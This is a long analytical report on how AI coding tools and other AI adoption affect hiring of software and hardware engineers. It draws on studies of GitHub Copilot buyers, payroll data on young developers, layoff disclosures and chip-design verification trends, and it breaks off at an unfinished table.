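Firms slowed their hiring, but there is no clear evidence that they lost more of their existing staff. Separations were 2.9% higher a year after the review, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and an increase of more than about 12% is unlikely. Job postings fell by about 14%, though this estimate is only weakly significant, and the time they stayed open didn't change detectably. The firms therefore seem to have wanted fewer people, which doesn't fit Rachitsky's suggestion that engineers have become harder to find.

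Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in the number of technical staff, but lower hiring takes years to show up in headcount. The average firm in the study has 823 technical workers and hires 17.7 a month. Cutting hiring by 7.6% for a year would mean 16 fewer hires, or 2% of its technical staff, and cutting it by 29% would mean about 62 fewer, or 7.5%. Adopters could therefore have noticeably smaller engineering teams than they would have had without AI, and the difference would have been hard to detect in this study.

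### Which engineers firms stopped hiring

The fall came mainly in junior jobs that involve a lot of coding. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate from LinkedIn job descriptions how much of each job was coding or closely related work, such as debugging. The average was 47% for software engineers, 19% for infrastructure engineers and 5% for design engineers, most of whom work on hardware and other physical products.

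| Type of engineer | Change in hiring after adopting Copilot | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

Raymond and Dillon couldn't detect a change in the hiring of experienced software engineers. They say it was unaffected, but the range of their estimate includes both a halving and a large increase. There is stronger evidence that junior and experienced jobs differed. Among junior jobs, hiring fell more in roles with more coding, while experienced jobs had no such pattern, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

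Some beginners may be entering the profession through roles that involve less coding. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most coding. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption reduces this share to 52%. Their estimates of the effect on junior hiring are positive in the other four roles (infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design), but too noisy to establish an increase.

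In the trials of autocomplete, junior developers got the largest productivity gains, yet these firms hired fewer of them. Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior jobs consist largely of separate coding tasks that someone else can specify and check. Experienced engineers are also responsible for design and for the result, so a tool that writes code replaces less of their job. They may also use Copilot to do work they used to hand to juniors.

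Experienced software engineers also faced higher standards. In the second half of the year after the review, new hires had on average 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's or doctorate. Hiring from outside the company fell by about 13%, so experienced engineers looking for a new employer had fewer openings too. Internal hiring didn't change detectably. These figures cover all reviewed firms, so the changes at firms that adopted Copilot because of the review should be larger. The education data are patchy because many LinkedIn profiles omit the degree's type or date.

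Raymond and Dillon also tested whether firms moved technical hiring to India, the most common offshore location in their sample. Hiring a year after the review was about 6% lower in India and 3% lower in firms' home countries. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a shift in either direction, but they don't support the idea that Copilot leads firms to move engineering jobs to India.

### How far the result extends

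Copilot explains at most part of the hiring slump at these firms. Their average technical hiring fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. Copilot accounts for 19% of that fall if it affected only the firms that adopted it because of a review, and about half if it had the same effect on every adopter. Firms that never bought Copilot also cut their hiring, from 2.7% of their technical staff a month in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. This supports the view that interest rates and pandemic over-hiring caused much of the decline.

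The study covers a single tool, which at the time mostly completed code and answered coding questions. The data end in June 2025, before Anthropic and Cursor launched versions of their coding agents for companies. Agents can do more of an experienced engineer's work, so hiring could also fall for more senior jobs. They also make larger projects affordable, which could lead firms to hire more engineers.

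A year is also a short time for new projects to appear. Raymond and Dillon can't see how much software the firms produced, so they can't tell whether demand for it had begun to grow. Managers may have cut hiring before Copilot saved any labour, because they expected that it would. If they overestimated the savings, some of the jobs may come back.

The firms in the study are large and old, averaging 8,284 employees and 47 years in age. A small company like Collie's, which could afford its first developer only because of AI, might hire more engineers instead. The drop in hiring across the economy may also be smaller than the drop at the firms that adopt AI, because a graduate whom one firm turns away may find a job at another. But it could be larger if adopters take customers from their competitors, who would then need fewer engineers.

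Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. The study therefore had unusually good records of who bought Copilot, but other researchers need Microsoft's cooperation to check the results.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Chen and Stratton found no matching change in employment when their 718 firms adopted AI coding tools. A larger Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), is also reassuring. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations with high AI exposure, including software developers, teachers and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records up to December 2024, then compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots with workplaces that didn't.

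After ChatGPT's release, employment, hiring and separations changed in the same way at Danish workplaces that had adopted AI and those that hadn't, even for people early in their careers. The data rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings and hours. Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it has in US payroll data, but workplaces that had adopted AI did not account for the fall. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which may be why their employers didn't need fewer people.

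Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, studied online job postings from about a million US firms between September 2023 and November 2025. They measured AI adoption by the share of businesses in each industry that told the Census Bureau they used AI, and separately by the share of a firm's earlier postings that asked for AI skills. Postings didn't fall with either measure, and they rose very slightly with the second. The average firm asked for AI skills in 1.6% of its postings, a level of adoption that Liu and Webber's estimates link to at most 0.13% more postings.

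The three studies differ in what they count as adoption and whose jobs they follow.

| Study | What counts as adopting AI | Jobs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Buying GitHub Copilot | Technical jobs at large firms | Hiring down 29% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Encouraging staff to use chatbots | 11 occupations in Denmark | No change |
| Liu and Webber | Working in an industry that uses AI, or advertising for AI skills | All US jobs posted online | No change or a tiny rise |

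Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much weaker step than giving engineers a coding tool. In Denmark, 41% of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers didn't promote them. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, trained staff and provided a company chatbot, only 28% used one every day. The two groups of workplaces therefore differed less than their employers' policies suggest.

Liu and Webber count all of a firm's postings together, so a bank that advertises ten fewer junior coding jobs and ten more sales jobs shows no change. They acknowledge that this could hide losses in some occupations. They also don't claim that AI caused the extra postings. Firms that advertise for AI skills are often building AI products, and may be growing for that reason.

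Selection could still affect the Danish study's results, but it is a smaller concern there than in a simple comparison of Copilot adopters. The size, age and other recorded characteristics of Danish firms explain almost none of the differences in their chatbot policies within an occupation. A more serious problem is that firms may cut hiring because they expect AI to replace workers, whether or not they have adopted it. If adopters and non-adopters both do this, comparing them shows no effect. Raymond and Dillon's method would miss these cuts too.

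Raymond and Dillon provide the strongest evidence on software engineers, because they observe purchases of a coding tool and count engineers separately, and their results don't depend on when firms chose to adopt. The other two studies are better evidence that AI had not caused a general fall in hiring by the time their data ended.

### Layoffs attributed to AI

Companies increasingly blame AI for layoffs, although layoffs will be a poor measure of its effect if it mainly reduces hiring. Employers attributed 142,393 US job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, according to the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that this was 21% of all the cuts counted and well over twice the 54,694 attributed to AI in the same period of 2025. The total covers every occupation, but even if all the cuts had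 been coding jobs, they would equal only 2.5% of the 5.7 million coders that Crane and Soto counted in 2022.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that companies often use AI as an excuse for layoffs. In February 2026, Block, which owns Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made it possible to work in smaller teams. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, reported "very limited gains in productivity" from AI and turned down Block's offer of a 75% raise to stay. An offer that large suggests Block still badly wanted some of its technical staff.

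Snap also had a financial motive. Besides facing the activist investor, it had lost money every full year since it went public in 2017, and its shares had fallen by more than 30% in 2026. Intuit, which makes accounting software, announced about 3,000 cuts in May, around the same time as deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. News reports linked the cuts to the deals, but Intuit's chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the cuts were aimed at management layers and jobs that mostly involved coordination.

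These cases show that an executive's explanation isn't enough to establish that AI caused a layoff, but AI may still have contributed. A company that has to save money may well cut the most jobs where it thinks AI can do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on the word of Intuit's chief executive after rejecting the explanations from Block and Snap, although a company can have reasons to deny AI's role as well as to exaggerate it.

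Surveys suggest that many companies cut jobs before AI can do the work. A survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, published by Harvard Business Review in January 2026 and cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, found that 21% had made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they had put into use. In another survey, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble.

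Narayanan and Kapoor treat anticipatory cuts as evidence that executives have fallen for a misleading story. They may be right about what AI can do, but people still lose their jobs in these cuts. Companies may have to reverse the cuts, however, if the expected productivity gains don't arrive. The survey is also hard to reconcile with one by the New York Federal Reserve, cited by Liu and Webber, in which very few firms in the bank's region reported laying people off because of AI. Some of the executives may have been counting jobs they left empty when people quit.

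### What New York's checkbox misses

New York's layoff notices attribute almost no job losses to AI. Since March 2025, the form has included a box for "technological innovation or automation", and companies that tick it must name the technology. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first year ticked the box, according to the National Law Review. Only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked it by late May 2026, and it accounted for about 0.2% of the workers affected.

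Differences in place and timing alone can't explain the gap between 0.2% in New York and 21% in the Challenger count. Telling investors that AI made a layoff possible can make a struggling business look efficient, while telling the state this brings no obvious benefit and may attract attention from regulators and unions. Employers may therefore overstate AI's role in public and understate it on the state's form. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb, quoted by Giella, also says that the state hasn't explained clearly enough what counts as a layoff caused by AI.

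The form also leaves out many job losses. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* that a layoff usually counts as a mass layoff only if it affects at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the site's staff, or at least 250 employees. A company that dismisses 20 engineers may not have to file the form. A company that stops hiring junior engineers, as the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study did in response to Copilot, doesn't have to file it either.

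California will have a similar limitation. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that a law signed in September 2026 will require companies to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, starting in July 2027, but won't change the size of layoff they must report.

A New York bill would come closer to measuring the effect on hiring. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Both houses passed it in June 2026, but its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in late August (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). The data would still be self-reported, and many companies may not know how many engineers they would have hired without AI.

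## Are junior engineers losing out to experienced ones?

US employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about a fifth since late 2022, while employment of developers over 30 has grown. AI probably explains part of the difference, but other factors also hurt young developers at about the same time. Large firms that adopted GitHub Copilot cut junior hiring by an estimated 40%, though that estimate is imprecise.

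The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million US workers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service representatives, and the least exposed includes cleaners and construction labourers.

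Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, but there would have been 110 if those occupations had kept pace with the others:

1 − 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 19%.

Nearly half of this gap therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025 on the same measure. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but those figures can't be compared with the 19% because they came from a calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm.

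Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their employers after 2022, as did other young workers. An age group can shrink without anyone losing a job, because people age out of it. Nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, and firms hired too few new graduates to replace them.

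### Young and older developers

Young software developers have done worse than the average for exposed occupations. In January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 20% since late 2022. The 20% figure is an actual fall in one occupation, whereas the 19% gap compares young workers across many occupations.

The study shows developers' employment by age only as a chart. A blog post, *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*, estimates from the study's November 2025 version that employment fell by 19% at ages 22 to 25 and rose by 14% at ages 41 to 49. The October 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which tracks the same payroll data, still shows large declines for the youngest developers, modest declines for the next-youngest and growth for the rest.

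The blog post also estimates that developers aged 22 to 25 make up about 8% of the profession, so a 19% fall in their number reduces the total by about 1.5%. Modest growth in the number of older developers easily outweighs that. Junior hiring could therefore have collapsed even though total developer employment has grown since 2022.

### How much of the gap did AI cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, so the researchers checked how much the gap in employment growth shrinks when they compare otherwise similar occupations. The table shows employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group of occupations relative to the least exposed group.

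| Compared with occupations that have similar | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Amounts of remote work | −15 points |
| Shares of college graduates | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference. No more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations have a degree, so the unadjusted comparison is partly between graduates and non-graduates. If the pandemic damaged students' education and made new graduates less attractive to employers, the damage would look like an effect of AI. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so adjusting for education may also remove some of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically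 significant.

Some of the decline also came before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained on those in the least exposed, by about 13 points as of mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, and by November 2022 they had already lost the 13 they gained. If the whole decline had been a correction, it should have stopped then, but another cause already at work in 2021 could have continued.

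National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, and those 2 points could be due to chance. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ mainly on education, health and public administration. The discrepancy therefore weakens conclusions about engineers less than conclusions about all young workers.

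The gap is almost the same size when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, so over-hiring by technology companies is unlikely to explain the general pattern. It could still explain much of the steeper fall among developers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) attributes the fall in young developers' employment to "various factors".

Remote work could be one reason junior engineers are losing out. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford policy brief, explains that beginners learn less on the job when their colleagues work from home, which gives employers less reason to hire them. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could account for the falling share of juniors among new hires in AI-exposed jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce this result with the ADP data, they still found a link with AI exposure. The two studies use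 different data and define juniors differently, so the disagreement is unresolved.

AI is a more plausible cause of the recent decline than of the earlier one. When the Stanford group applied its fullest set of adjustments in a February 2026 analysis, employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell significantly only from 2024. By then, AI was more capable and more companies were using it.

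Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used US résumés and job postings to compare firms instead of occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports their finding that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. The fall was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. Junior job postings also became less likely to mention tasks that AI can do, and interest rates can't easily explain that change. But firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that affect junior hiring, as Copilot's buyers did before they bought it.

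### Computer science graduates

Recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering have an unemployment rate of around 7.1%, according to the Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026). The New York Federal Reserve's figures, which Techstrong.it reports, also show whether graduates are "underemployed", meaning that they have jobs that don't usually require a degree. These figures use survey data from 2024, before coding agents spread.

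| Degree | Median early-career pay | Unemployed | Underemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer engineering | $90,000 | 7.8% | 15.8% |
| Computer science | $87,000 | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Philosophy | $52,000 | 5.1% | 47.1% |
| All degrees | $58,000 | 4.2% | 39.4% |

About 75% of computer science graduates who wanted work had a job that normally requires a degree, compared with about 50% of philosophy graduates. Headlines often focus instead on unemployment, which is less likely among philosophy graduates than computer science graduates. A preliminary analysis by Burning Glass, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), likewise found that young computer science graduates' prospects had clearly worsened but were still better than those of most other graduates.

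The whole graduate job market has weakened too. Unemployment among all recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* doubts that AI is the reason and points out that in 2017 recent graduates were more likely than they are today to be in jobs that don't require a degree.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a Census Bureau study, finds a larger role for exposure to AI. It scores each degree by how exposed its recent graduates' usual occupations are. The September version reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates with the most exposed degrees. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries.

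So many students chose computer science during the coding boom that unemployment among graduates would have risen even if firms had kept hiring as many of them as before. But the larger supply of graduates can't explain why fewer young developers have jobs. On its own, it would have increased the number employed or lowered their pay. In the ADP data, young developers' base pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because firms mainly stopped hiring for their lower-paid junior jobs.

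Revelio Labs' *Computer Science Has Hit Its High Water Mark* says that students are turning away from computer science as its financial advantage shrinks. In 2016, new computer science graduates earned about $19,000 more than mechanical engineering graduates from the same school, but by 2024 the difference was less than $10,000. But the Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI* finds no sign that students are avoiding degrees exposed to AI. Both could be right if students are leaving computer science for other exposed subjects.

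Fortune (2026) reports that such shifts have usually taken a few years, but that Goldman Sachs thinks this one may be faster because AI gets so much attention. If enrolment falls, unemployment among computer science graduates could later fall too, even if demand for them doesn't recover.

### Why firms want fewer juniors when AI makes them faster

Beginners often gain the most from AI. In a large call centre, an AI assistant helped novices and less-skilled staff resolve 30% more problems per hour but did not speed up the most skilled, according to SIEPR. Junior developers also gained the most in the trials of autocomplete. This might give firms a reason to hire more juniors, since each now produces more for the same salary.

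But AI that helps a junior engineer do a task may also let a senior engineer do it without the junior. Suppose a senior spends an hour explaining a routine task, a junior spends eight hours on it, and the senior spends another hour reviewing the result. AI cuts the junior's time to four hours, which doubles the junior's productivity. If the senior could give the same instructions to a coding agent and review its work just as quickly, the firm would save the remaining four hours too and would no longer need the junior for this task.

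This argument applies mainly to tasks that are easy to specify and check, which juniors do most often. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) tested it on managers at 1,435 German firms. Each manager was asked to imagine that their firm had a lasting need for extra capacity. A randomly chosen group read that the work was standardised and clearly structured, while the rest read that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who read about the more complex work were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. The experiment measures intentions, not hiring, and covers many kinds of entry-level work, but it suggests that juniors are vulnerable because of the tasks they do rather than their age.

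Someone also has to judge the AI's output, which takes experience. SIEPR describes an experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received an AI assistant. The less skilled ones had lower revenue and profit than similar entrepreneurs without it, because they followed generic advice that didn't suit their businesses. The more skilled ones picked out the suggestions that suited their businesses. A junior engineer who can't yet tell a sound design from one that only looks plausible may have the same problem with a coding agent.

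Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a related explanation. AI can reproduce codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, but is less able to replace the tacit knowledge people gain through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Employment of experienced workers did grow faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Young workers fared worse in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this pattern was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for education.

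Firms may still hire juniors but expect more from them. Westby and colleagues, cited by Rost and Stephany, found that junior software vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release, and that employers asked for more experience, problem-solving and communication in the junior vacancies that remained.

Even so, demand for experienced engineers may not rise. The German managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced staff over the next two years, though by less than it would reduce their hiring of beginners.

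### Who will train the next senior engineers?

Senior engineers developed their judgement partly by writing routine code and having someone correct it. If firms give that work to AI and stop hiring juniors, they may later run short of seniors.

A single firm has little reason to prevent this, because engineers can take their skills to another employer. Suppose a firm pays a junior $90,000 a year for two years, and senior engineers spend time worth $30,000 a year training them. If the junior's work is worth $100,000 a year, the firm loses $40,000 over the two years. If the engineer's work is then worth $30,000 a year more than their salary, they must stay another 16 months for the firm to recover the loss.

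Now suppose AI can do most of the junior's work, so the value of that work falls to $40,000 a year. The loss rises to $160,000, and the engineer has to stay for more than five years after training for the firm to break even. An engineer who leaves after two years costs the firm $100,000 overall, while the next employer gets a trained engineer without paying for the training. Every firm would prefer to hire engineers trained elsewhere, but if they all did, no firm would train new ones.

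The junior could in principle cover the cost by accepting lower pay, since the training raises their future earnings. But in this example, pay would have to fall from $90,000 to $30,000 to bring the firm's loss back to its old level, and few graduates could afford that.

A shortage of experienced engineers would take years to appear. In a profession of 100,000 people with 40-year careers, 2,500 have to join each year to keep the number constant. If only 2,000 join each year for a decade, the profession shrinks by just 5%, but it has 20% fewer people with under ten years' experience. Ten years later, it has 20% fewer people with 10 to 20 years' experience, and new recruits would need at least a decade to replace them.

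The argument depends on firms still needing as many senior engineers in ten or twenty years. If AI becomes able to design and review software reliably, training fewer people now could prove right. If it doesn't, rising pay for experienced engineers would encourage firms to train more juniors and encourage seniors to retire later, though neither would end the shortage immediately.

### Firms that still hire beginners

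*AI has torched the market for junior programmers* reports that IBM is tripling its entry-level hiring because it thinks juniors with AI can do work that used to require seniors. IBM is redesigning their jobs around talking to customers and specifying what software should do. If this works, juniors would practise judgement from the start instead of learning it through years of routine coding. But one company's hiring plan is weak evidence about the whole market, and the same post reports that Salesforce hired no engineers in its last financial year.

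The Associated Press reports that colleges say most of their computer science graduates eventually find jobs, increasingly at small firms that want help with AI. Jack Zemke, who studied computer science at Tulane University, sent out hundreds of applications with little success before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI among its staff. An AI start-up hired him the following summer.

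The ADP study would miss many jobs like these, because its main sample leaves out new firms and includes few with under ten employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but it still had few very small firms.

Evidence from other countries is also less clear. Rost and Stephany cite a study by Ando and colleagues of job postings in 110 economies. It found that postings for AI-exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones.

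There is no sign of a recovery yet among the larger, established US firms that ADP covers. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's monthly commentary on the data, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier. It was the 34th month in a row with a year-on-year fall.

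## Is hardware engineering following the same path?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from software. The past few years have been different for engineers who design chips, power systems and machines. They have seen little or no job growth, but pay has risen faster in the fields closest to AI. The table uses data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers.

| US occupation | May 2019 | May 2025 | Change |
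|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware engineers | 67,880 | 76,660 | +13% |
| Electrical engineers | 185,570 | 198,750 | +7% |
| Electronics engineers | 128,800 | 96,900 | −25% |
| Mechanical engineers | 306,990 | 296,810 | −3% |
| Software developers and testers | 1,406,870 | 1,874,630 | +33% |
| All occupations | 146.9 million | 155.5 million | +6% |

The four hardware occupations together lost 3% of their jobs. The Bureau changed its estimation method between these dates, so small differences mean little. Some of the drop among electronics engineers may also come from employers giving similar jobs a different title. Chip designers have no separate category, and many are counted as computer hardware engineers, but only about a fifth of that group work in semiconductor and electronic component manufacturing.

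The number of computer hardware engineers may have peaked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics earlier estimated it at 82,660, apparently for May 2023. The fall of 6,000 since then is probably too large to be sampling error.

Pay has risen fastest in the fields closest to AI infrastructure. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median pay rose by 5.3% for electrical and electronics engineers and by 4.3% for computer hardware engineers between May 2024 and May 2025. It rose by 3.0% for all workers, 2.0% for developers and testers, and 1.7% for mechanical engineers. IT Brew's *Hardware engineers got a pay bump in 2025* (2026) reports a 15% rise for hardware engineers, using data from Levels.fyi, a site where technology workers report their own pay. Its users aren't a random sample, so the official figure is a better guide to the whole occupation.

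There is little data on hardware hiring. Rachitsky finds that technology companies' job openings are growing fast, but mostly outside software, and those openings aren't necessarily in hardware engineering. Haddow (2026) reports in *Global semiconductors hiring slows after Q1 surge* that chip companies' hiring jumped early in 2026 and then slowed, but this is a sponsored article from a company that sells hiring data.

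Official projections have moved in opposite directions for hardware and software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical and Electronics Engineers* projects employment growth of 8% between 2025 and 2035, up from 6.9% in the previous round. The projection for mechanical engineers rose from 9.1% to 11%, while the one for software developers fell from 16% to 10%. The Bureau projected 7% growth for computer hardware engineers between 2024 and 2034.

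These projections are probably somewhat optimistic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics accounts for AI's effect on demand, and expects data centres' electricity needs to help make utilities the fastest-growing sector. But as with developers, it leaves out most of AI's possible effect on the number of engineers each project needs. The projected growth is also small. These hardware occupations would add about 61,000 jobs in total over a decade, fewer than software would lose if the number of developers fell by 4%.

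### How chip designers automated their own work

Until the 1980s, engineers drew most chips gate by gate. A gate is a tiny circuit that performs one logical step, such as switching on only when both of its inputs are on. Logic synthesis, which spread from the late 1980s, lets an engineer describe a circuit's behavior in a language that looks like computer code. For a circuit that adds two numbers, the engineer writes something like "sum = a + b", and the software chooses and connects hundreds of gates. Other programs then place the gates on the chip and route the wires between them.

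Chip design software is the closest precedent for AI coding tools, because it automated the step between describing a design and producing it. Chips then became far more complex. Intel's 386 processor had 275,000 transistors in 1985, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022, about 290,000 times as many. Manufacturers made this possible by shrinking transistors, but engineers also needed the software, because nobody could have drawn 80 billion transistors by hand.

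Design teams grew too, mostly by adding verification engineers, who build simulations of a chip to test whether it behaves as intended before it is manufactured. The *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) gives the average number of engineers on a chip project at its busiest point.

| | 2007 | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design engineers | 7.8 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
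| Verification engineers | 4.8 | 11.0 | 11.4 |
| Verification engineers' share | 38% | 52% | 53% |

In 2022, hardware projects still had about one verification engineer for each designer, and some processor projects had as many as five per designer, according to Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*. Designers also spent 49% of their time on verification. If verification engineers did nothing else, verification took up about three quarters of all engineering time on an average project.

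The work of checking a chip grows faster than the work of designing it because the chip's parts interact. Suppose each part can be in ten states. Two parts have 100 combinations and six have a million, but designing six parts takes only about three times as much work as designing two. Engineers can't test every combination, so they have to work out which ones matter.

Even so, teams grew much more slowly than chips did. In 2020, projects with over 80 million gates had about 34 engineers at their peak, while those with under a million had about ten. The larger chips had at least 80 times as many gates but needed only three and a half times as many people.

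The same shift towards checking happened with FPGAs, chips that customers can reprogram after manufacture. Between 2012 and 2020, the number of verification engineers per FPGA project grew by 5.5% a year, while the number of designers grew by 1.5%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Trends In FPGA Verification Effort And Technology Adoption*.

This history supports the view that automation moves engineers towards verification, but it is weaker evidence about total employment. The surveys began about 20 years after logic synthesis appeared, so they can't show its first effects. They count engineers per project, but not the number of projects or where people work. About a quarter of the respondents in 2020 were in India. Siemens, which runs the surveys, sells verification tools and benefits if customers think verification is a growing problem. Most of the growth in team size had happened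 by 2014, although chips kept getting more complex.

Synthesis tools also left most verification to people. AI can write tests and trace faults, so verification may not absorb as many engineers this time.

### What AI does in hardware design now

The best-known research on AI in chip design concerns layout. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system could arrange a chip's main blocks in under six hours, with results as good as or better than human experts'. Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested their own reconstruction of the method in 2023 and found that older algorithms often did better. Google replied that Kahng's team had not first trained the system on earlier chips. Design-software companies such as Synopsys and Cadence advertise large time savings from AI layout tools, but the figures are their own.

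Faster layout may not save much engineering work, because software already did most of the layout. The AI mainly replaces older algorithms and the time engineers spent tuning them.

AI has more labour to save in verification. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, based on Siemens' 2026 survey of 604 people, reports that 82.8% used AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across the verification process. Respondents used it most for finding the causes of faults, writing tests and analysing which parts of a design the tests had covered. The survey's definition of AI includes machine-learning methods much older than chatbots, so the 82.8% figure doesn't measure the spread of agents.

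The respondents reported higher productivity and faster fault-finding, but the survey didn't measure either. Verification engineers spent 41% of their time tracing and fixing faults in 2020. If AI halved that time, each could do about 26% more work, which is close to the gain from agents in software.

Chip designs have not yet become more reliable as AI use has grown. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on chips said their chip was ready for production after its first manufacturing run, down from 14.4% in 2024. That 5% is only about 16 people. Siemens changed how it recruited respondents in 2024, so Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises caution in comparing these figures with earlier ones.

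The survey doesn't establish why the rate fell. Many respondents now work on AI chips and other processors whose hardware, built-in software and security features interact in complicated ways. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a finished product can fail under real conditions even if every part passes its tests. AI may be helping engineers keep up with harder designs, in which case the rate would have fallen further without it.

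Mechanical engineers can give software the loads a part must bear, the space available and the material, and it generates possible shapes. Engineers still have to decide whether a factory can make the part at a reasonable cost and whether it will survive years of use. There seem to be no trials of AI in mechanical design comparable to those in software engineering, so any figure for the productivity gain would be a guess.

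### Why hardware is harder to speed up

A software company can often correct a mistake within hours and send the update to every customer. A chip company may instead have to redesign the circuit, pay millions of dollars for new masks (the stencils that print the circuit onto silicon) and wait months for the factory. Suppose AI saves $500,000 of engineering on a chip, and another manufacturing run would cost $10 million in masks and delays. If using AI raises the chance of needing that run by five percentage points, the expected cost rises by $500,000, which cancels the saving.

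Safety rules add another fixed stage. In 2020, 42% of chip projects followed a safety standard, such as those for cars, aircraft or medical devices. Prototypes of physical products also take time to build and test. If a pump takes 12 months to design and 12 to test and certify, halving the design time cuts the time to market by only 25%.

These obstacles protect engineers' jobs from rapid automation, but they also limit how much cheaper the product gets, and so how many new projects AI makes worthwhile. The smaller engineers' share of the product's cost, the more strongly customers have to respond to a lower price before engineering jobs grow. That share depends heavily on how many copies the company sells. For example, a chip might cost $50 million to design and $10 a copy to make.

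| Copies sold | Manufacturing cost | Engineers' share of total cost | Elasticity needed for job growth |
|---|---|---|---|
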